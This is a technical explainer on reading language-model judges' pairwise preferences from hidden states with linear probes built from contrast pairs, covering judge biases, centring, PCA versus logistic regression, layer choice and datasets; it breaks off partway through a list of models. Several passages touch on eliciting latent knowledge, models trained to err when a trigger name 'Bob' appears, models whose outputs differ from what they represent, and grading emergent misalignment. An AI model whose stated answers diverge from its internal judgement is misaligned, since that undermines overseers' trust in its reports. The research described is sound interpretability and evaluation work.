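# Reading a language model's pairwise preferences with linear probes trained on contrast pairs

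## How language models judge texts, and what a probe reads instead

An LLM judge is a large language model that rates texts or chooses the better of two. Companies and researchers use LLM judges to compare versions of a chatbot, rank competing models and label training data, because human raters are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice and compared judges' choices with about 3,000 votes from experts and 3,000 from the public. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

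People usually get a model's judgement, or verdict, by reading its output. One can also look for a preference directly in the numbers the model computes before it produces any output, using a small classifier called a linear probe. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted such probes to contrast pairs, each consisting of two copies of one prompt that differ only in the answer at the end. They found that the probes usually matched human preferences better than the same models' verdicts did.

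### Scoring one text, choosing between two

A language model can judge texts by direct scoring, where it rates one text at a time, say from 1 to 5 for coherence, or by pairwise comparison, where it picks the better of two. Zheng and colleagues noted drawbacks to both. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of competitors, so 10 chatbots make 45 pairings and 100 make 4,950. Direct scoring avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences, and its scores tend to vary between judge models.

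The format can also change the judgement. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave Google's Gemma-3-12B two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5 when asked for a rating, but rejected "similar" when the prompt offered only the labels "similar" and "dissimilar". Most work on probes concerns pairwise comparison, since a choice between two texts suits a classifier with two classes.

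### From token probabilities to a verdict

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A chatbot picks one token from that distribution, but a researcher with access to the probabilities can use them directly. A typical pairwise prompt presents two texts as "Choice 1" and "Choice 2", followed by a question such as which is more coherent. Maiya and colleagues then compare the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". Suppose "1" gets 0.48, "2" gets 0.32, and other tokens get the remaining 0.20. The model then prefers the first text, with a strength of 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.32) = 0.60.

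Direct scoring allows something similar. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, noticed two problems with taking the judge's number at face value. One digit, such as the 3 on a five-point scale, tends to dominate. Models also mostly return whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals, so many texts tie. Their method, G-Eval, weights every possible score by its probability and adds up the results:

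$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Here $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the possible scores and $p(s_i)$ is the probability the judge assigns to $s_i$. For example, a judge might score two summaries from 1 to 5. Its probabilities for the five scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05 for the first summary, and 0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.05 for the second. The most likely score is 3 for both summaries, but their weighted scores are 3.20 and 2.75.

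On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, the weighting raised the average rank correlation between GPT-3.5's scores and the human ones from 0.346 to 0.401. GPT-4's correlation rose only slightly, from 0.502 to 0.514. OpenAI did not provide GPT-4's token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 answers and used the frequency of each score as its probability. Alignment researchers now grade misbehaviour in much the same way. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o rates answers from 0 to 100. If it gives 30 a probability of 60% and 40 a probability of 40%, the final score is 34.

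Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran a broader test in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. The probability-weighted mean beat the most likely token in 92 of 120 cases, and much of the gain in direct scoring came from ties. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave both texts the same most likely score in 35% of comparisons, and the weighted mean was still 69% accurate on those. Having the model write out its reasoning before the score narrowed the distribution and often lowered accuracy. The probabilities behind an answer therefore contain information that the written answer leaves out, and a probe is a way to look for more of it in the activations from which the model computes those probabilities.

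### Position, length and style

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the text shown first, or second, whatever its quality. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. The test was hard because both answers came from the same model. Position matters most when the texts are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Newer small models can still do badly. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama3-8B-Instruct judged 76.2% of sampled answer pairs inconsistently after a swap, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 25.3%.

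The size of position bias varies a great deal between models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human votes, and measured how far the win rate of one position differed from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Repeating a comparison does not expose the bias, since Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts very reliably. The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a modest 0.041 on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons on SummEval in which position affected that model's answer. The model chose the second text under both orders in 794 of them, and the first text under both orders in only one.

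The standard fix for position bias is order averaging, in which the researcher shows the judge the pair in both orders and averages the probabilities. Suppose the judge gives text X a probability of 0.70 when X comes first, but only 0.40 when text Y comes first. The judge picks whichever text comes first, but the average for X is 0.55, so X wins narrowly. This average is correct if the judge would give X 0.55 without any bias and adds 0.15 to whichever text comes first. Maiya and colleagues explicitly state the assumption that the bias is consistent. If coming first added 0.25 to X's probability but only 0.05 to Y's, half the difference, 0.10, would remain in the average.

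Accuracy can depend on whether the results from the two answer orders are averaged before or after the model's verdict is taken. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B judge pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer. Accuracy was 56.7% when they took a verdict from each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities and then decided. Contradictory verdicts produce a tie, whereas averaged probabilities still favor the answer that the model preferred more strongly.

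Order averaging doesn't correct other biases and can expose them. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, ran 50 judges on eight benchmarks and found that order averaging raised mean agreement with human labels from 0.577 to 0.625. But on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better, agreement fell from 0.483 to 0.456, which is below chance. They attribute the drop to a bias towards longer answers, which position bias had partly hidden.

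Judges probably rely on length and formatting because these often accompany quality. On MT-Bench, Mukherjee and Sitaram correctly predicted the human choice 62% of the time from answer length alone. But these cues can mislead judges when they don't match quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two human annotators, who judged only 30 of the pairs, chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the judges.

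The same judges also differed on length. Llama 3.3 70B favoured expanded answers by 0.44 on Soumik's scale, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011. The results may conflict because Norman and colleagues used ordinary MT-Bench answers and a single rubric, whereas Soumik built pairs in which one answer was a longer version of the other. Soumik also found that position bias is now negligible, at most 0.04, but the two texts in that test were identical and the judges could declare a tie, which is a less obvious choice when texts are merely similar.

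### Hidden states and the linear probe

Inside the model, each token has a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them with information from earlier tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation, at that layer. After the last layer, the model compares the final token's hidden state with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. The better the match, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

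A little algebra shows what this means for a verdict. Write $h$ for the last hidden state, after the rescaling that models apply at this point, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the stored vectors of the tokens "1" and "2". In the standard design,

$$\frac{P(\text{“1”})}{P(\text{“1”}) + P(\text{“2”})} = \sigma\big((u_1 - u_2)\cdot h\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The verdict therefore depends on a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state. The model learned these weights while learning to predict text of every kind, so they may not be the best weights for telling good texts from bad.

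A linear probe keeps the weighted sum and replaces the weights:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

With a toy hidden state of (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and $b = 0$, the sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, and the sigmoid turns this into 0.75. To find $w$ and $b$, a researcher collects hidden states from many examples with known labels and runs logistic regression, which finds the values that make those labels most probable. This doesn't change the language model. The researcher then tests the probe on examples not used in the fitting.

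Probes can target any property with labels. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the label is whether a judge's verdict would change if the two texts were swapped, and the probe predicts this from hidden states recorded in only one order. The classifier is deliberately simple. A large network might compute the answer from other information in the hidden states, but a weighted sum can compute very little, so its success suggests that the hidden states already contained the answer in an accessible form.

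To compare probes with verdicts, Maiya and colleagues report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Say that people preferred the first text in 50 of 100 comparisons, and that a judge picks the first text 60 times and is right in 45 of those. Its precision is 45/60, or 0.75, and its recall is 45/50, or 0.90. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.90}{0.75 + 0.90} \approx 0.82$$

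The maximum F1 score is 1. On such balanced data, a coin flip scores about 0.5, but a judge that always picks the first text scores 0.67 if one computes F1 for that answer alone. A middling F1 score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

### Missing, or present and not expressed

Mukherjee and Sitaram ask, in nearly these terms, whether a model whose verdict disagrees with people lacks the information for the right judgement, or has it in its hidden states but doesn't express it in the output. Only a better judge will help if the information is missing, but if it is present, a probe with a few thousand extra weights might recover it from the existing judge.

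Feldhus and colleagues give some reason to take the second possibility seriously. In the five models they examined, the middle and late layers compute a judgement that different output formats share, and separate components near the end translate it into a rating or a label. Errors could enter during that translation. But a successful probe does not settle whether the second possibility is true. Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims, and a probe's accuracy tests only the first: that one can decode a preference from the hidden states, that changing the hidden states changes the verdict, and that the judge used the decoded preference to reach its verdict.

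Reading hidden states requires access to a model's internals, which companies selling closed models do not normally provide. The evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Maiya and colleagues used four families, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, in sizes from 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, and Mukherjee and Sitaram went up to 405 billion. This evidence does not cover the leading commercial judges, which may have less to gain from probes. Norman and colleagues found that small, cheap models tended to have the worst position bias, although GPT-5.4, at 0.083, did worse than several open-weight models.

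## How the probe is built, with labels and without

A language model's hidden state after reading "the more coherent summary is Choice 1" differs from its hidden state after reading the same text ending in "Choice 2". Maiya and colleagues assume that the difference depends partly on the digit itself and partly on whether the answer agrees with the model's own judgement of the summaries. Their method removes the effect of the digit, and a linear probe then reads the judgement from what remains. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the main parts of this method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to find out whether a model treats a statement as true, even when its output is false.

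### The prompt and its two endings

The probe uses the same pairwise prompt as the verdict, but Maiya and colleagues write the reply themselves. They make two copies of "Between Choice 1 and Choice 2, the more coherent summary is Choice", ending one with "1" and the other with "2". The two copies form a contrast pair. The model only reads these replies, whereas the verdict compares the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2".

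Maiya and colleagues run the model on both copies and record the hidden state of the last token, which is the digit. The hidden states can differ only there, because each one depends only on the text so far and the copies are identical before the digit. They take the state after the last decoder block, the last layer, and before the final normalisation, which rescales the state just before the model computes token probabilities.

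The verdict and the probe therefore use different hidden states. The verdict comes from the token before the answer, where the model predicts which digit comes next. The probe uses the state of the digit itself, after the model has processed the answer. Using the digit's state is a deliberate choice that some other probes don't make. Mukherjee and Sitaram, for example, show the texts in both orders without supplying an answer, and read the hidden state just before the model would give one.

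### Subtracting and centring

Write $\phi(x_i^+)$ for the hidden state when comparison $i$ ends in "1", and $\phi(x_i^-)$ for the state when it ends in "2". Maiya and colleagues assume that each state is approximately a sum of features, most of which the two copies share. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\phi(x_i^+) = s_i + a^+ + k_i^+ + \epsilon_i^+, \qquad \phi(x_i^-) = s_i + a^- + k_i^- + \epsilon_i^-$$

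Here $s_i$ stands for everything the copies have in common, such as the topic, the two texts and the question. The term $a$ is the effect of the digit, which is the same in every comparison. The term $k_i$ reflects whether the answer agrees with the model's judgement, and $\epsilon_i$ is whatever is left. Subtracting one state from the other gives

$$\phi(x_i^+) - \phi(x_i^-) = (a^+ - a^-) + (k_i^+ - k_i^-) + (\epsilon_i^+ - \epsilon_i^-)$$

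The shared part $s_i$ cancels. This helps because hidden states vary with everything the texts are about, and a probe fitted to single states would have to separate the preference from the rest of this variation.

The effect of the digit, $a^+ - a^-$, is still there. Centring removes it. Let $\mu^+$ be the mean of all the states that end in "1" and $\mu^-$ the mean of all those that end in "2". Maiya and colleagues subtract these means first:

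$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

The contrast difference is then

$$d_i = \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \big(\phi(x_i^+) - \phi(x_i^-)\big) - (\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

As the right-hand side shows, centring amounts to subtracting the average difference from every difference.

For example, a model might have hidden states that contain only two numbers, and be given four comparisons between summaries. The first number depends on whether the answer names the better summary, and the second on whether it names the longer one. Both also depend on the digit and on what the summaries are about.

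| Comparison | Better text | Longer text | State after "1" | State after "2" | Raw difference | Contrast difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Choice 1 | Choice 1 | (11, 6) | (4, 4) | (7, 2) | (2, 1) |
| B | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | (9, 1) | (2, 1) | (7, 0) | (2, −1) |
| C | Choice 2 | Choice 1 | (4, 6) | (1, 4) | (3, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| D | Choice 2 | Choice 2 | (8, 3) | (5, 3) | (3, 0) | (−2, −1) |
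| Mean | | | (8, 4) | (3, 3) | (5, 1) | (0, 0) |

The single states are hard to interpret. After "1", the first number is 9 in comparison B, where Choice 1 is better, and 8 in D, where it is worse. The pattern is clearer in the raw difference, whose first number is 7 whenever Choice 1 is better and 3 whenever Choice 2 is. But both values are positive, so a classifier that picks Choice 1 for any number above zero would always pick it. Subtracting the mean difference, (5, 1), turns 7 and 3 into 2 and −2, and the sign then identifies the better choice in all four comparisons.

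The mean captures the digit because the digit adds (5, 1) to all four raw differences. It leaves out the preference, which adds 2 to the first number in A and B and subtracts 2 in C and D, and so averages to zero. Length also averages to zero, because it adds 1 to the second number in two pairs and subtracts 1 in the other two. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) gives a general version of this argument for data in which each of the two answers is correct equally often.

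Centring should also remove position bias if the bias is constant. A constant bias towards the first text makes "Choice 1" seem more fitting by the same amount in every comparison, so it becomes part of the mean difference that centring subtracts. Order averaging relies on the same assumption. If the bias is stronger for some pairs than for others, part of it remains after either method.

### When one answer is more common

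The argument for centring holds only if the two answers are about equally common. Suppose Choice 1 is better in nine comparisons out of ten. The mean of the first number is then 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.6 instead of 5. After centring, the value is 0.4 when Choice 1 is better and −3.6 when it isn't. The signs are still correct, but a little noise could turn 0.4 negative. If Choice 1 is always better, the mean is 7 and every centred value is zero, so centring removes the preference as well as the digit.

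With pairwise comparisons, a researcher can balance the labels by putting the texts in random order. This doesn't work for questions such as whether a piece of code is malicious, since most of the available code is harmless. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their data beforehand, which requires knowing them. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) name imbalance as one of three reasons the usual tests make methods that work without labels look better than they are. They fitted probes to sequences of computer commands of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe. No method they tried worked reliably on any of the three challenges.

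A researcher applying the probe to new comparisons also has to choose which means to subtract. Burns and colleagues normalised each dataset separately when they moved a probe from one to another, and Laurito and colleagues likewise normalised their test data. This requires no labels, but it does require a roughly balanced batch of new comparisons. To score comparisons one at a time, a researcher would have to reuse the means from the original data, which might not suit a different kind of text.

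### Fitting the probe with labels

For the supervised probe, Maiya and colleagues model the probability that people prefer Choice 1 as

$$P(\text{Choice 1 preferred}) = \sigma(w \cdot d_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is again the sigmoid function. There is no constant $b$, because centring does the same job. In the example, a probe with weights (1, 0) and $b = -5$ would classify the raw differences exactly as a probe with weights (1, 0) and no constant classifies the centred ones. For a supervised probe, then, centring is mostly a convenience.

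To fit the weights to the human labels, logistic regression can start from $w = (0, 0)$, where every probability is 0.5, and repeatedly move $w$ in the direction that improves the fit fastest. At the start, A and B each contribute half their contrast difference to this direction, (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). C and D have the opposite label, so each contributes minus half its contrast difference, (1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5). The sum is (4, 0), so $w$ moves along the preference axis. The length weight stays at 0 because length agrees with the labels only half the time.

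With $w = (1, 0)$, the probability for Choice 1 is $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ in A and B, and $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$ in C and D. Larger weights would fit these four labels better, since the example has no noise. Software usually adds a penalty on large weights to keep them from growing without limit.

Using the difference also makes the probe symmetric. Swapping the two members of a contrast pair turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$ and a probability of 0.88 into 0.12, so the probabilities of the two answers always add up to 1. Burns and colleagues fitted their logistic regression to the two centred states side by side, which takes twice as many weights and doesn't guarantee this symmetry. They treated that regression as a ceiling for their unsupervised methods.

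Earlier work had found that the supervised version works well. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes 12 datasets and a set of models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Logistic regression on contrast pairs was the best probing method tested for recovering the correct answer. Maiya and colleagues used the same combination to judge texts. They fitted and tested their probes on separate random halves of a dataset. In their main supervised experiments, they fitted the probes on 5,000 labelled comparisons and tested them on the rest.

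### Fitting the probe without labels

The unsupervised probe uses the same contrast differences but replaces logistic regression with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. The calculation starts from the covariance matrix of the $N$ contrast differences,

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i\, d_i^{\top}$$

For any direction $w$ of length 1, the variance of the points along it is $w^{\top}\Sigma w$. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance:

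$$w^{*} = \underset{\lVert w\rVert = 1}{\arg\max}\; w^{\top}\Sigma w$$

In linear algebra, this is the eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with the largest eigenvalue. For the four comparisons above,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The variance is 4 along the preference axis, 1 along the length axis and 2.5 halfway between them. The first principal component, which is calculated without the labels, is therefore the preference axis. The contrast differences have values of 2, 2, −2 and −2 along it, and a threshold at zero separates the comparisons in which Choice 1 is better from the others.

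This works only if preference has the largest variance of all the features that differ between the two copies. Maiya and colleagues expect this to hold in most cases once centring has removed the digit. There is some reason to think it could, because the variance of a difference equals the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. The research group EleutherAI pointed this out in a 2024 write-up of mostly unsuccessful attempts to improve on Burns and colleagues' methods.

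If a feature has variance $v$ along some direction, the difference between its values in the two states has variance $v + v - 2v = 0$ when the values are the same and $v + v + 2v = 4v$ when they are opposite. PCA on the differences therefore ignores shared features and favours those that flip when the answer flips. A judgement about whether the answer is correct should flip in this way, but unfortunately so should a record of whether the answer names the longer text.

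Suppose the model stores length on a scale three times as large. The contrast differences become (2, 3), (2, −3), (−2, 3) and (−2, −3), with variances of 4 and 9. PCA now picks the length axis, so the probe chooses the longer text every time, which is correct in A and D but wrong in B and C. Logistic regression still finds the preference. The pushes from the four comparisons are now (1, 1.5), (1, −1.5), (1, −1.5) and (1, 1.5), which still add up to (4, 0).

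Burns and colleagues pointed out that such a change of scale need not affect the model's behaviour, because one can stretch a direction in a hidden state and shrink the weights that read it in later layers to compensate. A large variance therefore doesn't prove that a feature affects what the model does. They also tried a variant that doesn't depend on scale, which looks for a direction along which the points form two tight, well-separated groups. This variant would not distinguish preference from length in the example above, because both split the points perfectly.

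Imbalance can cause the same failure. In the original example, if Choice 1 is better in a share $p$ of the comparisons, the variance along the preference axis is $16\,p(1-p)$, which is 4 at 50%, 1.44 at 90% and 0.76 at 95%. If the longer text is still Choice 1 half the time, the variance along the length axis stays at 1. At 95%, PCA would pick the length axis instead of the preference axis, even though the model represents both exactly as before.

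The same problem occurs in real models. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) measured how well each of the first five principal components separated correct from incorrect answers in Llama-2-7B. They compared hidden states from the answer token with those from the full stop right after it.

| Dataset | Token | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
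| Which country a city is in | answer | 99% | 63% |
| Which country a city is in | full stop | 51% | 97% |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | answer | 94% | 47% |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | full stop | 53% | 92% |
| Likelier cause or effect (COPA) | answer | 54% | 71% |

One token after the answer, the information was still present in the city and review data, but something else varied more. These results support Maiya and colleagues' choice to read the answer token. The COPA result in the last row is less reassuring. Even at the answer token, the first component was barely better than chance, and COPA items look much like an LLM judge's task. Each describes an event, and the model has to pick "choice 1" or "choice 2" as the more likely cause or effect.

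Schouten and Bloem looked into why, using a closely related method that also ranks directions. They examined the COPA items with the most extreme values along the method's top direction and found that this direction tracked how pleasant the named event was. For example, when a host serves dinner, the value was high for the answer that the guests go hungry and low for the answer that they are gracious. The method's second direction identified the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

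### Which end means "better"

Even when PCA finds the right axis, someone has to choose the sign, because if $w$ is the direction of largest variance, so is $-w$. In the example, the data has the same variance along (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but (1, 0) gets all four comparisons right and (−1, 0) gets all four wrong.

Burns and colleagues tried both signs on the test data and reported the better accuracy. This uses the labels and makes a useless probe look slightly better than it is. Most of their test sets had 400 examples. If the classes are balanced, a probe that guesses at random on a set that size will usually score slightly above or below 50%, and taking the better sign raises its average to about 52%. Canavan and colleagues similarly choose the sign with the higher AUROC, the probability that a random correct example scores higher than a random incorrect one.

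A cleaner solution is to set the sign with a few labelled examples and test the probe on others. EleutherAI did this with labelled training data. Few labels are needed because the sign has only two possible values. If a probe with the correct sign is right 80% of the time, a majority vote over 11 random labelled comparisons will pick the correct sign in about 99% of cases. A probe that is right 55% of the time would need far more comparisons, but it would hardly be worth using.

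Burns and colleagues also described a way to find the sign without labels. If the probe has separated true from false and puts two statements into opposite groups, one is true and the other is false, so the combined statement "both are true" must be false. The group the probe puts the combined statement into is therefore the false one. They presented this as possible in principle but did not use it in their evaluations. For text comparisons, it would require the model to judge a claim about two pairs of texts at once.

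Another option is to choose the sign that agrees more often with the model's own verdicts. This needs no human labels either, but it fails if the verdicts are worse than chance, as they are on some adversarial tests.

Maiya and colleagues don't explain how they set the sign of their unsupervised probes. They mention sign only when comparing the directions of different probes, which they call similar "up to a sign flip". They seem to have set it, because if the signs were left to chance, about half of the probes would be wrong most of the time, but all 30 F1 scores they report for unsupervised probes tested on a different dataset are at least 0.70. The code might show how they did it, but the July 2025 version of their paper still describes releasing the code as a future plan. If they used the test labels, as Burns and colleagues did, the effect on scores this high would be small, but the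 probes would not be completely free of human labels. Anyone who uses one in practice would also need a way to choose the sign.

### The PCA probe in 2022

In the 2022 work, PCA was a secondary method. Burns and colleagues turned ten datasets, on matters such as the sentiment of a film review or the topic of a news article, into questions with two possible answers. Their main method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a probe so that the probabilities it gives to the two answers add up to 1. They included PCA partly to show that the direction is easy to find. They compared both with calibrated prompting, which shifts the threshold on the model's output until it gives each answer half the time. Averaged over datasets and prompts, the accuracies in percent were:

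| Model | Calibrated prompting | PCA probe | CCS | Logistic regression (with labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.7 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 70.1 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

On average, the PCA probe scored within about one point of CCS and about three points above calibrated prompting. Most of the advantage over prompting came from T5 and GPT-J, whose prompted answers were poor. On UnifiedQA, which was better at answering questions, prompting beat the PCA probe. The average excludes a sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. On T0, the PCA probe scored 65.3% and prompting scored 90.5%. These results fit the idea that a probe helps most when a model encodes information that its answers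 don't reflect well, but with so few models the pattern could have other causes.

Logistic regression outperformed PCA by a much larger margin, nearly 14 points. Evidently, the direction of largest variance in these hidden states was often not the best one for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Some of the 2022 prompts already had the form that Maiya and colleagues later used. For news topics and story endings, Burns and colleagues listed two options and completed the prompt with "choice 1" or "choice 2". Those questions have a correct answer, but Maiya and colleagues extended the approach to qualities such as coherence or empathy, where the label records human raters' judgments. They also used newer models that were further trained to follow instructions and match human preferences.

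### The choice of layer

Maiya and colleagues read the last layer in their main experiments. To check this choice, they fitted both kinds of probe at every layer of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, using MT-Bench. The supervised probes improved smoothly from layer to layer and levelled off 40 to 50% of the way through the model. The unsupervised probes had F1 scores of about 0.5 in the early layers, close to chance, and then jumped to a maximum of about 0.8. This jump occurred in the first half of the model, and earlier in the larger models within each family.

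Maiya and colleagues suggest that this happens because a supervised probe only needs the preference to be present, while an unsupervised one needs it to be the strongest feature. The worked example shows how a gradual change could produce a jump. Suppose the variance along the length axis stays at 1, while the variance along the preference axis grows from 0.8 to 1.2 over a few layers. When it passes 1, the first principal component switches from length to preference, and the unsupervised probe's accuracy goes from 50% to 100%. Logistic regression would find the preference in all of these layers. In a real model with noise, the accuracy of logistic regression would rise gradually as the preference became easier to distinguish.

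This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. One could test it by checking whether the preference direction is already present as a lower principal component in the layers before the jump, as Schouten and Bloem found for the full stop.

In these models, both kinds of probe stayed near their best performance through to the last layer. Maiya and colleagues note that the last hidden state is also the easiest to obtain in common software. Laurito and colleagues, however, got higher accuracies between 50% and 90% of the way through the model, and chose layer 24 of Mistral-7B, which is at 75%. Burns and colleagues found that CCS worked better on the middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA than on the last ones. They took this as a sign that the probe was doing more than repeating the model's output, since the middle layers are further from the output.

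Labels can also enter an unsupervised method through the choice of layer. Canavan and colleagues used the layer at which CCS performed best on a set of maths problems, and measuring that performance requires the correct answers. Always using the last layer avoids this but may miss a better layer.

### Computing cost

Running the language model takes most of the compute, which Maiya and colleagues measure in forward passes, each a single run of the model over a prompt. A contrast pair takes two passes, one for each ending. Prompting with order averaging also takes two, one for each order of the texts. Prompting without order averaging would take only one but would leave position bias in place.

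The probe could take less compute than this count implies. The two copies are identical up to the last token, and standard software can store intermediate results for text it has already processed. The software could therefore process the shared part once and then each digit separately, which would take little more compute than one pass. Order averaging can't save as much this way because swapping the texts changes most of the prompt.

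Fitting the probe adds little computation. Logistic regression on 5,000 contrast differences is a small calculation by the standards of language models, and PCA has an exact solution. PCA gives the same direction every time, apart from the sign, but CCS starts from random weights and can end up with different probes. Burns and colleagues trained CCS ten times on each dataset and kept the run with the lowest training loss. Schouten and Bloem trained it 30 times on each of nine datasets, and accuracy varied widely on some of them, for example from 49% to 90% on a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

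For large datasets, EleutherAI notes that one can update the covariance matrix as the data come in, without storing every hidden state. Memory use then depends only on the size of the hidden state. Each hidden state in Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 numbers, so the matrix has about 67 million entries and takes up roughly 270 megabytes, far less than the model itself. Standard algorithms can find the first principal component without calculating the others.

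## Comparisons with prompted and fine-tuned judges

In their main experiments, Maiya and colleagues compared probes with prompting on seven datasets. Unsupervised probes matched the labels better than prompting did in nearly every case. Supervised probes did better still, and also beat fine-tuned versions of the same models. The result for unsupervised probes is more reliable, because the supervised probes were trained on labels that the prompted judges didn't have, and the fine-tuned judges were trained on each example only once.

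### The datasets

| Dataset | What the model compares | What decides the better one |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Two chatbot answers to a user | Majority vote of human raters |
| NEWSROOM | Two summaries of a news article | Ratings of informativeness, relevance, fluency and coherence |
| SummEval | Two summaries of a news article | Ratings of coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance |
| HANNA | Two stories written from the same prompt | Ratings of relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity |
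| ROCStories | Two endings to a short story | Which ending fits the story |
| MCTACO | Two answers to a question about a passage | Which answer is more sensible |
| CaTeRS | Two events from a story in scrambled order | Which event happens first |

NEWSROOM, SummEval and HANNA measure text quality, which is partly a matter of opinion. ROCStories, MCTACO and CaTeRS test common sense and have correct answers. MCTACO, for example, covers facts about time, such as whether a holiday lasts longer than a walk.

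MT-Bench and the common-sense sets already offer a choice between two options, but the text-quality sets contain single texts rated from 1 to 5. Maiya and colleagues turned these ratings into pairs, following *Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). For example, if people gave one summary a 4 for coherence and another summary of the same article a 2, the first is the right answer to "Which summary is more coherent?"

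Liu, Zhou and colleagues preferred pairwise comparisons because chat models learn partly from data in which people choose between two answers, so a model's standards might be closer to people's when it compares texts than when it rates them. They first tried to correct a model's ratings by rescaling them so that each score would be as common as it was among human raters. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points on HANNA but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on SummEval, so the errors did not come only from scoring too high or too low overall.

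Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that ranking the texts by pairwise comparisons generally matched human ratings better than scoring them directly. For coherence on NEWSROOM, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.32 with direct scoring to 0.55 with comparisons for Mistral 7B, and from 0.55 to 0.64 for GPT-4 Turbo. For consistency on SummEval, however, Mistral 7B's correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.30. The researchers attribute such exceptions to the human scores, since 86.7% of the summaries had a 5 for consistency.

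Skewed ratings also leave few clear pairs. If 86.7% of summaries have the top score, two random ones will both have it about 75% of the time. Maiya and colleagues don't explain what they did with ties. Averaging several raters' scores would break some ties, but a pair might then differ only because one of three raters gave a 4 instead of a 5. The label for such a pair reflects one person's opinion, and no judge could predict it reliably.

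### The models and the prompted judges

Maiya and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models:

- Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters
- Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion
- Qwen 2.5 in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion
- Mistral Nemo, Small and Large, with 12, 22 and 123 billion

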